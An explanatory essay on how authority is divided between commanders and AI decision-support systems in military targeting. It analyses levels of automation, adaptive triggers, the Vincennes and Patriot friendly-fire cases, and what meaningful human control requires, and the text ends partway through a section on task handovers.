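# Adjustable human authority in military AI command systems, and what meaningful human control requires

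## What is being divided when a commander and an AI share a decision?

Computers have helped military commanders choose and attack targets for decades. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and proposes options to a person who formally makes the decision. Older systems followed fixed rules, such as a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large volumes of data, and armed forces use them to identify possible targets, rank threats and propose plans of attack. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq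 war. By early 2026 every American combatant command (the top-level headquarters that run operations) had licences for it.

How much work to hand to an AI command system is an open question, and adjustable authority is one family of answers. An authority level is a stated division of one task between human and AI, such as "the AI proposes, the human must approve". Under adjustable authority, that level can change during an operation, depending on the task, the threat or the time available. The standard for any such scheme is meaningful human control, the disputed requirement that human involvement in the use of force be real and not only formal.

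### One target through the cycle

Armed forces organise attacks as a targeting cycle, the sequence from finding and identifying a possible target to approving, carrying out and assessing an attack. Doctrines divide this cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and sometimes happen in reverse order.

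Suppose some military vehicles are hidden near a village. Before anyone notices them, a commander has already decided the campaign's goal, such as stopping rocket fire on a town. People do nearly all of this goal-setting. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for it is probably still more aspiration than fact, though computer wargames may influence the goals indirectly.

The software matters much more in the second phase. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways work through a case in which analysts ask the system to find and prioritise targets in an area. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts by civilians who have seen unusual military movement. It produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An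 analyst picks the vehicles from the list and asks for ways to strike them. The system then pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions, looking for combinations that lower the risk to civilians and friendly troops. The scenario is plausible. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target.

Then new intelligence arrives that the vehicles are about to leave. The analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in the area. The system has one, but its munition has a larger blast radius, so the system also gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander who must authorise the strike and a military lawyer now weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to the village. Most people mean this moment when they speak of "the decision".

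In dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear or move during an operation, execution has its own smaller cycle. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) lists the steps as find, fix, track, target and engage, followed by an assessment. Software can help locate and track the target and, once the commander has approved, write and send the order to the unit that will fire. Allies do not all agree on where in the cycle someone must positively identify the target. In a comment on NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintained that only dynamic targeting always places this identification in the execution phase, at the "fix" step. After the strike, software can estimate the damage from new images, and an analyst or commander judges whether the attack achieved its purpose.

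By the time the commander approves, the system has helped determine which vehicles anyone looked at, what they probably are, which weapon is offered and how many civilians may die. People may never look at a site that the system ranks low. The commander still holds the decision right, meaning the power to approve, veto or act. But an approval also depends on an estimate of what is true and a judgment of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Software can supply most of the estimate. It can also supply some of the judgment, because whoever sets the ranking rules has already chosen how much weight each factor gets.

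Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI cuts processes that take hours or even days down to seconds. These statements can both be true, because the promise covers only the last step and most of the time saved comes from the steps before it. Those earlier steps seem likely to become even more automated, because the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to wider use of AI in designating targets (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*).

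The law of war puts three duties on whoever attacks the vehicles. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that limit the harm, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. People may use automated tools to help them meet these duties, but how far they may rely on the tools is legally disputed.

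### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the wording of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Many other definitions are similar, though the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition.

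Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems in two ways. An autonomous weapon operates only in the execution phase, whereas decision support can be used at any point in the cycle. The weapon also carries out a general decision that people made earlier ("attack radars of this type in this area"), whereas a decision-support system informs a person who is deciding about a particular radar. The difference matters most when the software is wrong. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed until a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore tend to be limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to switch the weapon off, while safeguards for decision support depend on whether users can challenge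 or disregard what they see.

Whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends partly on how its owners choose to run it. The same American Patriot air-defence system can run in a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has detected and selected, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises. However, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each engagement.

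If an operator approves every recommendation without checking any, each attack is the one the machine would have made alone, only a few seconds later. Blanchard and Bruun describe such decision support as a de facto autonomous weapon. They say that speed and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, both make this more likely. Their example is the Israeli system Habsora ("the Gospel"), which reportedly recommends targets in Gaza from pooled intelligence. A human formally authorises each strike, but the system is reportedly set up to make moving from recommendation to attack as easy as possible. This doesn't prove that its operators approve blindly, because a description of the software can't establish how they behave. But calling a system "decision support" does little to establish how much the human decides. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly object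 to the word "support" because it presupposes that the software strengthens the human role.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for this division is "the loop", meaning the process that leads to a decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can act while supervised by an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts with no human input. The Pentagon's terms roughly match these. A semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, has a human in the loop, and an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon has one on the loop.

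DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop describing humans as in, on or out of the loop, mainly because the right term depends on which process is being considered. The article uses adaptive cruise control as an example. A driver who steers and switches the cruise control on and off is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a fighter pilot who directs a drone "wingman" flying alongside could be described as in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, would apparently consider that pilot out of the loop, since he puts any human who only gives the initial order in that category.

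The terms also leave out the quality of the human's involvement. An officer is "in the loop" whether they have two hours and the full file or five seconds and a green button. DiNapoli is right about both faults, but the vocabulary is too common to avoid, and it does little harm if people name the task when they use it. "In the loop for approving the strike, on the loop for tracking" is clear, but would be ambiguous without the tasks.

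### Command and control

Armed forces have long divided authority among people, and they distinguish command from control. Roughly, command means setting the purpose and bearing the responsibility, and control means directing the execution. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) relies on more exact definitions from Australian doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is the narrower authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, and it includes responsibility for implementing orders. The commander's intent links command and control. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end, and subordinates can act within it when no further orders reach them.

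Giving the AI control while the human keeps command suits a robot that carries out orders, but it fits decision support badly. The doctrine puts making decisions under command, and decisions are what this software works on. A program that ranks the hidden vehicles third on a list is doing more than executing an order. Hepworth and colleagues argue for something near this division, because they expect the human role to move from control towards command as machines become more autonomous. Blanchard and Bruun report that states agree responsibility rests with humans and cannot be transferred to a machine. A commander can therefore remain fully responsible for decisions while exercising less and less of the judgement behind them.

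That worry predates the current software. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to a history that one of the concept's originators gave for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The term was first applied to autonomous weapons, and Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. As the phrase spread, people dropped the part about attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted that the object of control could then be the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer", a description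 that fits careless decision support better than an autonomous weapon. Even so, the international debate long focused on the weapon at the end of the process. Reports from Gaza and Ukraine widened it, because humans there were approving what systems proposed, so the presence of a human no longer settled whether control was meaningful. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) uses this point to criticise the AI company Anthropic, which in February 2026 refused to have its models in fully autonomous weapons. It argues that such a red line may be worth having, but that it suggests human authorisation is the central safeguard, when authorisation may not be enough.

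### Why not one fixed rule?

A single rule for approving attacks would not suit both the vehicles near the village and a missile seconds from impact. If a named person had to examine the evidence and approve every attack, the decision about the vehicles would take some minutes longer and the target might be lost, which many people would accept. The missile, however, would hit before anyone could approve a response. This is why the Patriot and the naval system Aegis, which the United States fielded in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators activate that function. A rule that lets the system fire unless someone stops it suits missile defense, but at the village it would turn a classification error into a strike unless somebody caught the error in time.

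The problem gets worse as the number of targets grows. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners may have prepared many of those targets well beforehand, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone thought about each. But reviewing every target with the same care would require either a great many reviewers or a slower campaign.

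Official language already allows the level of human control to vary. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and in 2016 the American mission to the UN described the phrase as deliberately flexible, because the right level changes with the circumstances. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase is specific enough for an operator to know what to do in a given situation. Designers of adjustable schemes try to fill that gap by varying the level, with tight control for the village and loose control for the incoming missile. They then have to write down what each level permits and who or what may change the level during an operation.

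## How is a level of human authority written down?

The scale that most people start from was drawn up for undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a distant operator and a computer could jointly run a vehicle with mechanical arms, and they set out ten ways of dividing a decision between the two. Their table ran to three pages, so people usually work from a condensed version, which goes roughly like this:

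1. The human does everything, and the computer offers no help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer suggests one option and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
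9. The computer acts and informs the human only if the software determines that it should.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

An officer "in the loop" could be at any of the first five levels. For weapons, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6, because it changes what happens when the human does nothing. Silence from a commander who is distracted or cut off counts as refusal at level 5 but as consent at level 6, even though the screen may look almost the same.

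### A level for each stage

A single number for a whole system doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. It gives each stage its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A radar that sweeps the sky by itself is highly automated at the gathering stage even if people do everything else.

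The two tables below apply this to invented systems. The first pair of systems defends a ship against whatever is flying towards it.

| Stage | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering | Radar tracks all contacts; an operator chooses which to query | Radar tracks and queries all contacts automatically |
| Analysis | Screen shows speed, height and course; an operator decides what the contact is | Software labels the contact "missile" and ranks the threat |
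| Decision | Software lists the available weapons (level 2) | Software recommends one shot (level 4) |
| Action | Fires only if a human approves (level 5) | Fires only if a human approves (level 5) |

The second pair supports a planned strike on the vehicles hidden near a village.

| Stage | System C | System D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering | Analysts choose the areas and sources to search | Software searches every feed and shows the top 20 sites |
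| Analysis | Analysts identify the vehicles and estimate how many civilians are nearby | Software supplies the identity, a confidence level and a civilian-harm estimate |
| Decision | Planners draw up the options; software checks ranges and fuel | Software proposes one target with one weapon |
| Action | Sends the order only if the commander approves | Sends the order only if the commander approves |

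A policy that requires human approval for every attack treats A like B and C like D. But the commander using D sees one candidate with a name and a casualty estimate already attached. To disagree on the merits, the commander would have to ask for analysis that nobody on the staff has done.

In other systems, the modes differ only at the last step. The Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes a ship self-defence system that merges data from several sensors into one picture and ranks the threats. Operators can use it as a decision aid that recommends when to engage, or put it in automatic mode, in which it fires the weapons itself.

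Mistakes may be more tolerable at some stages than at others. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that automated information gathering and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even when it is only 70% reliable. Automated decision and action depend more on whether people trust the machine to the right degree. Greater tolerance for errors in analysis is plausible where users can still see the raw evidence and have time to look at it. It is a poor guide to air defence, where the analysis stage produces the judgement "this is a missile", which largely determines what the crew does next.

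### What a full specification contains

Even a level for every stage doesn't tell the officer on watch what they may do tonight. A usable specification needs at least eight entries. A ship's captain might fill them in like this for incoming missiles:

- **Task:** firing the ship's defensive missiles. Tracking and jamming have their own entries.
- **Area:** within 15 kilometres of the ship.
- **Period:** from entering the strait until leaving it.
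- **Target class:** anti-ship missiles, never aircraft.
- **Default level:** level 6, so the system fires unless someone vetoes.
- **Who may change the level:** the captain, or the senior watch officer if the captain can't be reached.
- **Time limit:** ten seconds from the alert.
- **Meaning of silence:** consent.

For the vehicles near the village, a commander would more likely write level 5, a limit of perhaps twenty minutes, and that silence means refusal, so the request lapses if nobody answers. The time limit and the meaning of silence have to appear together, because with a limit alone, nobody knows whether the weapon fires when the time runs out. The commander would also need to write down any rule that changes the level automatically.

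A recent Brazilian proposal organises permissions quite differently. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe a coordinating AI agent that breaks an officer's request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents. What the agents may do depends on the kind of use:

- In administrative use they can search and combine non-sensitive data fairly freely, but they only produce reports and analyses.
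- In strategic use they see consolidated intelligence and write analyses and scenarios, while general officers and the defence ministry decide.
- In operational use they can correlate information across a whole theatre and propose courses of action, which the operational commander must approve.
- In tactical use they may see live sensor data but can only give alerts and suggestions, and any action that affects weapons stays under direct human control.

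This works well as a scheme for access to data because it follows the chain of command and the need-to-know principle, but as a statement of authority it leaves most of the eight entries blank. If one drone's camera finds the vehicles and the theatre commander orders the strike, the case is both tactical and operational, and the two sets of permissions differ. The proposal also lets agents help prioritise targets by criteria the command has set, so systems C and D would both comply. A mandatory approval gate implies that silence means refusal, but Braga and colleagues give no time limit and don't say who could change a permission during an operation.

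They do ask designers to define, for each application and kind of use, the points at which a human must approve. The missing entries could go in those definitions. The scheme has no prototype yet, but it is more definite than some of its competitors. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, give humans the "high-level decisions" and autonomous systems their "assigned tasks", a division that all four systems in the tables could satisfy.

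### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

Crews of the naval Aegis system and the land-based Patriot system have set authority levels in advance for decades, and both systems have shot down aircraft by mistake.

Aegis combines a radar with the computers that control a ship's weapons. The radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew can enter "doctrine statements", which pair conditions with automatic actions. A statement might cover, for example, fast, low contacts that come from a certain direction and send no friendly signal. The Navy's specification for its technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes this as inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The captain also gives the crew written battle orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Battle Orders*, a Navy teaching slide,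 tells captains to cover the choice of equipment modes and to consider how much latitude the tactical action officer should have in releasing weapons. The level of human authority on such a ship is therefore written partly in the software and partly in the captain's orders.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows that Captain Will Rogers made the decision to fire and turned the firing key himself. The public version has nothing under the heading "Combat Systems Doctrine", so outsiders can't tell which automatic reactions the crew had enabled. It records that the ship's only working close-in gun was in automatic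 anti-air mode with "hold fire" switched on. That setting is hard to place on a ten-step scale because the mode was fully automatic but a human had blocked the gun from firing.

The radar data were accurate. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off and transmitted a civilian identification code throughout. The errors came afterwards, mostly from people:

- An operator queried the contact's identity with a "range gate", the band of distance from which the equipment accepts replies, set over the airport. The gate doesn't follow a moving target unless someone moves it by hand, so it may have caught the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The crew labelled the contact an F-14 fighter.
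- A coordinator then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers thought that stress had led him to perceive what he expected.
- The captain's air-warfare adviser passed these reports on without checking the readout directly in front of him.
- The captain was looking at large screens that couldn't show altitude in real time, and he had them set to the gunboats.

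Aegis also could not identify an aircraft's type, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said nobody had ever advertised that it could. In the four-stage model, information gathering was automated and worked. People did most of the remaining stages in the seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and firing, and the captain had under a minute to decide.

The crew's division of labour made things worse. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer at the coordinator's console and removed a double check on the reports. He also practised "command by negation", in which subordinates announce what they are doing and carry on unless the commander objects. His silence therefore already counted as consent among the humans, and he depended even more on what his adviser told him.

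The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought that the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that any single piece of information would have determined the decision, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. Both men were judging their own forces, and both thought Captain Rogers's decision was reasonable given what he had been told. Crist's view fits the sequence of events better, because Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles and held off, then decided to fire within about half a minute of the first report that the aircraft was descending.

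### Patriot in 2003

In the Patriot accidents, much more of the work was automated. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) distinguish a semi-automatic mode (management by consent), which needs the crew's response, from an automatic mode (management by exception), which fires automatically.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The two incidents killed three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory review, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign, including these two.

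It is not entirely clear which mode the batteries were in. According to the MIT slides, the shootdowns are believed to have happened in automatic mode. But the British account of the Tornado shootdown, quoted by The Register (2004), refers to inexperienced troops "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", which suggests that the crew had some part in it. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, describes the operating protocol only as "largely automatic".

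According to the Board's summary, the Patriots had no general air-defence role in this war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The restriction on targets therefore already excluded both aircraft they shot down, but the software had misclassified each one as a permitted target. A specification entry such as "missiles, never aircraft" is only as reliable as the classifier that applies it.

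Even an accurate classifier could produce this result. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Two fatal misclassifications in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would look very good in most tests. But enemy missiles were so rare that those two errors made up nearly a fifth of the American engagements. The Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1 and thought the automatic protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war.

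The crews were poorly equipped to catch such errors. According to the Board, the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, the displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions, and a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. Operators had learned to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

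Hawley traces the trouble further back. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but operator training and procedures didn't take this into account. As designers automated more functions, they left crews to handle whatever the system couldn't, with little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Training consisted largely of rote drills.

The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which makes sense when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, but the *Vincennes* had plenty of both. Hawley's standard is harder to meet. It requires soldiers to be the ultimate decision makers, and accepting the machine's recommendation uncritically doesn't count. A Patriot moved from automatic to semi-automatic mode would no longer fire when the operator does nothing, but that change alone wouldn't necessarily meet Hawley's standard.

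### Ladders and joint work

Critics object that the ladders describe what a machine does and leave out the work that people and machines do together. A single scale from manual to automatic also implies that any increase in automation reduces human control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

The accidents support much of this objection. After the *Vincennes* inquiry, Crowe wanted engineers to look at having Aegis show on the large screens whether a contact was ascending or descending. This would have automated a bit more of the analysis, but it would also have given the captain more control, because he would no longer have needed a shouted report for that information. A ladder can't represent a change that increases both automation and control. It also leaves out the informal checks that sometimes save a crew. The Register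 quotes a witness who saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!"

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also offers some experimental support. It compared different divisions of labour in a simulated control task. While the computer worked properly, people gained most from having it carry out the actions, but they recovered less well from failures if they had been taken out of that part of the task. Results were worse when human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Nobody could predict this from a ladder, where sharing a job looks like a safe midpoint. The four-stage model does better because it separates the parts of the task, and Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". But the model still classifies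 the machine's functions and leaves the human's work to be inferred from what remains, which is roughly how Patriot's designers treated that work.

Still, the objection is weaker when levels are used to write down permissions. An order has to specify whether the weapon fires if the operator stays silent. "Level 5" or "level 6" specifies this in a way that a crew can follow and an investigator can check later, while "human and AI work as a team" leaves that question open. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's later five-level scale for weapons also ranks levels of control, but defines them by how the human deliberates.

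A simpler fix is for the specification to also state what the approver must look at before approving and who makes the second check. Crowe proposed something close to this in 1988, when he wrote that one of the ship's air-warfare officers should confirm or reject important reports, such as one that an aircraft is descending, especially when the captain is about to fire. On the *Vincennes*, this check would have meant looking briefly at the console.

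## What makes the level change during an operation?

The ship captain's written entry for incoming missiles named two people who could change the authority level, so the scheme is adaptable, meaning that a human changes the level. In an adaptive scheme, the system changes it when a condition is met, such as when it is tracking more than four missiles at once. Many designs mix the two. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes a mixed design for people who control groups of robots, in which the human normally picks the level and the system picks it only under strict time limits.

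An adaptable scheme requires the crew to choose the level, which adds work when they may already be busy. It also relies on them to judge their own state, and *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022) cites research in which people were overconfident and inaccurate about their own workload and performance. The officer who most needs help may therefore not ask for it.

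An adaptive scheme removes that burden, but the software then decides how much it may do. With weapons, there is also a danger that an operator will miss the notice of a change from level 5 to level 6, where silence counts as consent, and authorise a shot by doing nothing.

US Army Cyber Command uses a slow adaptable scheme, which its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described in October 2026. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that staff watch AI agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. For now a human stays in the loop for all work, and every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. Because the board rules on one task at a time, a change in an agent's authority is unlikely to surprise an operator during an operation, but this process would be far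 too slow for missile defence. The daily check may also be less thorough than it sounds. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, so each check would have to cover three months of an officer's work.

### What the triggers measure

An adaptive rule needs something to measure. The examples below are invented, but the triggers are typical.

| Trigger | Example of a rule | Who gains authority | How it can go wrong |
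| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload | Six alerts are unanswered | AI | The operator may be studying one alert closely |
| Threat | Four or more missiles are inbound | AI | Decoys or misclassified aircraft raise the count |
| Time left | Impact is less than 30 seconds away | AI | The estimate assumes that the contact is a missile |
| System confidence | The classifier is less than 90% sure | Human | Software can be sure and wrong |
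| Uncertainty | Sensors disagree, or civilian traffic is heavy | Human | The human may know no more than the software |
| Lost communications | The commander has been out of contact for a minute | AI, or nobody if the system stops | An enemy can jam the link |

An enemy can deliberately set off several of these triggers. If the AI gains authority whenever the link fails, the enemy can remove the commander from the decision by jamming the link. System confidence is an unreliable trigger for a different reason, which is that software can be confident but wrong. In the Patriot accidents, for example, a rule that called for a human only when the software was unsure would not have protected the British Tornado if the software had been confident that it was a missile.

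Using more triggers doesn't necessarily help. Hussein and Abbass cite an air traffic control experiment in which an adaptive system worked better when it estimated workload from brain signals alone than when it also used task complexity. They add that nobody understands well how to combine such indicators. Thresholds are also hard to set. In other work they cite, raising the workload threshold gave operators more to do and only sometimes improved their grasp of the situation.

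### Workload as a trigger

Adaptive systems typically respond to workload, according to *SAHRTA* (2020), a design for human-robot teams. Too much automation can leave operators with too little to do, and too little can overload them, so the system is meant to keep their workload between these extremes.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) reports a simulator test in which software estimated each operator's mental workload in real time and the machine gave more help when it was high. Each of the 24 participants ran a swarm of surveillance drones, which involved reading messages about possible targets, keeping drones in useful zones, and finding and neutralising vehicles. When the estimated workload was high, the display flashed unread messages and zones without drones. When the estimate reached overload, the machine also began to make decisions, such as treating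 every empty zone as worth watching and sending drones there.

Operators with the aid dealt with messages better and detected a larger share of the vehicles than operators in an earlier run without it, but they did not neutralise significantly more of them. They spent less time under high workload, but their time in overload, when the machine took over some of the decisions, did not differ significantly. Rauffet suggests that this is because operators who find more targets have more to deal with. That seems plausible, and something similar could happen in a targeting headquarters, where software that finds targets faster gives the approving officer more to approve. Because the comparison is between two separate runs of the experiment, differences between the participants may explain part of the result.

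Zhou and Liao prefer to use performance as the trigger, because automation that saves effort can also make people less aware of their situation. They cite an experiment in which automatic target recognition turned on depending on how well participants noticed changes. Participants had a lower workload and better awareness than when the aid was always on or always absent. But the system needs the right answer to score the human, and in targeting often nobody knows it until after the strike. Zhou and Liao face a similar problem in their own field, construction safety, and propose predicting performance from brain signals, which would require staff to wear electrode caps.

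Some of the most favourable results come from scheduling work on an aircraft carrier's deck. *A hierarchical human-machine-collaborative decision-making method for carrier-based aircraft flight planning*, a Chinese study, simulates a carrier modelled on the American Nimitz class. A learning algorithm orders the launches, recoveries and support work on deck. The human commander gives feedback, and a switching function adapts the collaboration between commander and AI. On average, the method cut the total completion time of the support work by 20.9% and waiting time by 31.2% compared with baseline algorithms. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't separate the effect of switching from that of better scheduling. Deck scheduling is a sensible place to try switching because a bad schedule mostly wastes time, but for the same reason the results are a weak guide to using it when approving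 strikes.

### An equation for authority

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, put the change of authority into an equation. Their model follows six quantities over time: human expertise, AI competence, the human's trust in the AI, shared awareness (how closely the two picture the situation alike), the AI's authority and the human's mental workload. The AI's authority changes at this rate:

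rate = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

They apply it to an imaginary operation. A joint force wants to use a cyberattack to disable an air-defence network in a coastal city for 60 minutes, so that crewed aircraft can get in. Civilian services share the infrastructure, so the attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt maritime traffic control. A human and an AI have an hour to assess together whether the strike would be proportionate. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25, uncertainty at 0.35 and the AI's authority at 0.20.

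With these values the rate is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or +0.18, so the AI's authority starts to rise. Maathuis and Cools write that authority "must fall whenever uncertainty spikes", but with their numbers it doesn't. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, even its maximum subtracts only 0.25, which leaves the rate at +0.0175. Authority can fall only after trust or shared awareness has fallen. At maximum uncertainty, a small loss of trust, to below about 0.36, would be enough. At the scenario's uncertainty of 0.35, authority would stop rising but not fall even if trust dropped to zero, provided that awareness stayed the same. That uncertainty could lower authority by itself from these starting values only if its weight exceeded 0.76, about three times the weight they chose.

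The equation also sets how fast the AI's level of authority changes, not the level itself. If trust, awareness and uncertainty stayed at their starting values, the AI's authority would keep rising and pass 1 in under five units of time. Most commanders would probably expect the level to stay steady under steady conditions.

In the simulation, human expertise and AI competence improve for the first 30 minutes, authority rises cautiously, and a score weighing military advantage against civilian harm stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses, authority drops steeply, and the score turns negative. The score is positive for 44% of the window, and Maathuis and Cools treat this result as a legal failure that requires the force to delay, abort or replan. They conclude that the model reproduces the behavior expected from doctrine.

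This is weak evidence for the rule. No humans took part, so the result only shows what the equations imply. The score falls partly because the model makes military advantage depend on the AI's authority, but disabling the air defences is worth the same to the pilots whoever did the analysis. Proportionality concerns what a commander expects when deciding on an attack, and the law sets no required share of the planning hour.

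There is also a problem in the workload equation, which reads:

rate = θ₁ × task rate − θ₂ × (1 − AI authority)

Maathuis and Cools describe the last part as the relief that comes from handing work to the AI, and the bracket as the share of work that people still do by hand. If so, the sign is the wrong way round. When the AI's authority is 0.2, the equation subtracts 0.8 × θ₂ from the human's workload, and when the AI does everything it subtracts nothing, so the human gets the most relief when doing nearly all the work. To match the text, the equation should subtract θ₂ × AI authority. Supervising a more powerful AI can add work, and another part of the model allows for that, but they don't explain this term that way.

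The sign matters because, when workload passes a threshold, a safety rule elsewhere in the model cuts the AI's authority and slows the flow of tasks. Cutting the AI's authority relieves the human under the printed equation, but under the corrected one it hands work back to someone who is already overloaded. The rule then helps only if slowing the flow removes more work than the cut in authority adds, and in a battle the enemy controls much of the flow. Rauffet's system instead gave the machine more to do at overload, so designers don't agree on which way this trigger should move the level.

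### Handing a task over

A change of level often involves a handover, in which a task passes between AI and human while it is under way. Handing a task back to a human is usually harder than handing one to the AI. Suppose a watch officer has left 30 contacts to the software for two hours. The software then finds one it can't classify and hands it over 25 seconds before possible impact. The officer must find the contact and learn its course and height, and what the crew has already tried. If that takes 30 seconds, the officer is formally in charge but has no time to decide.

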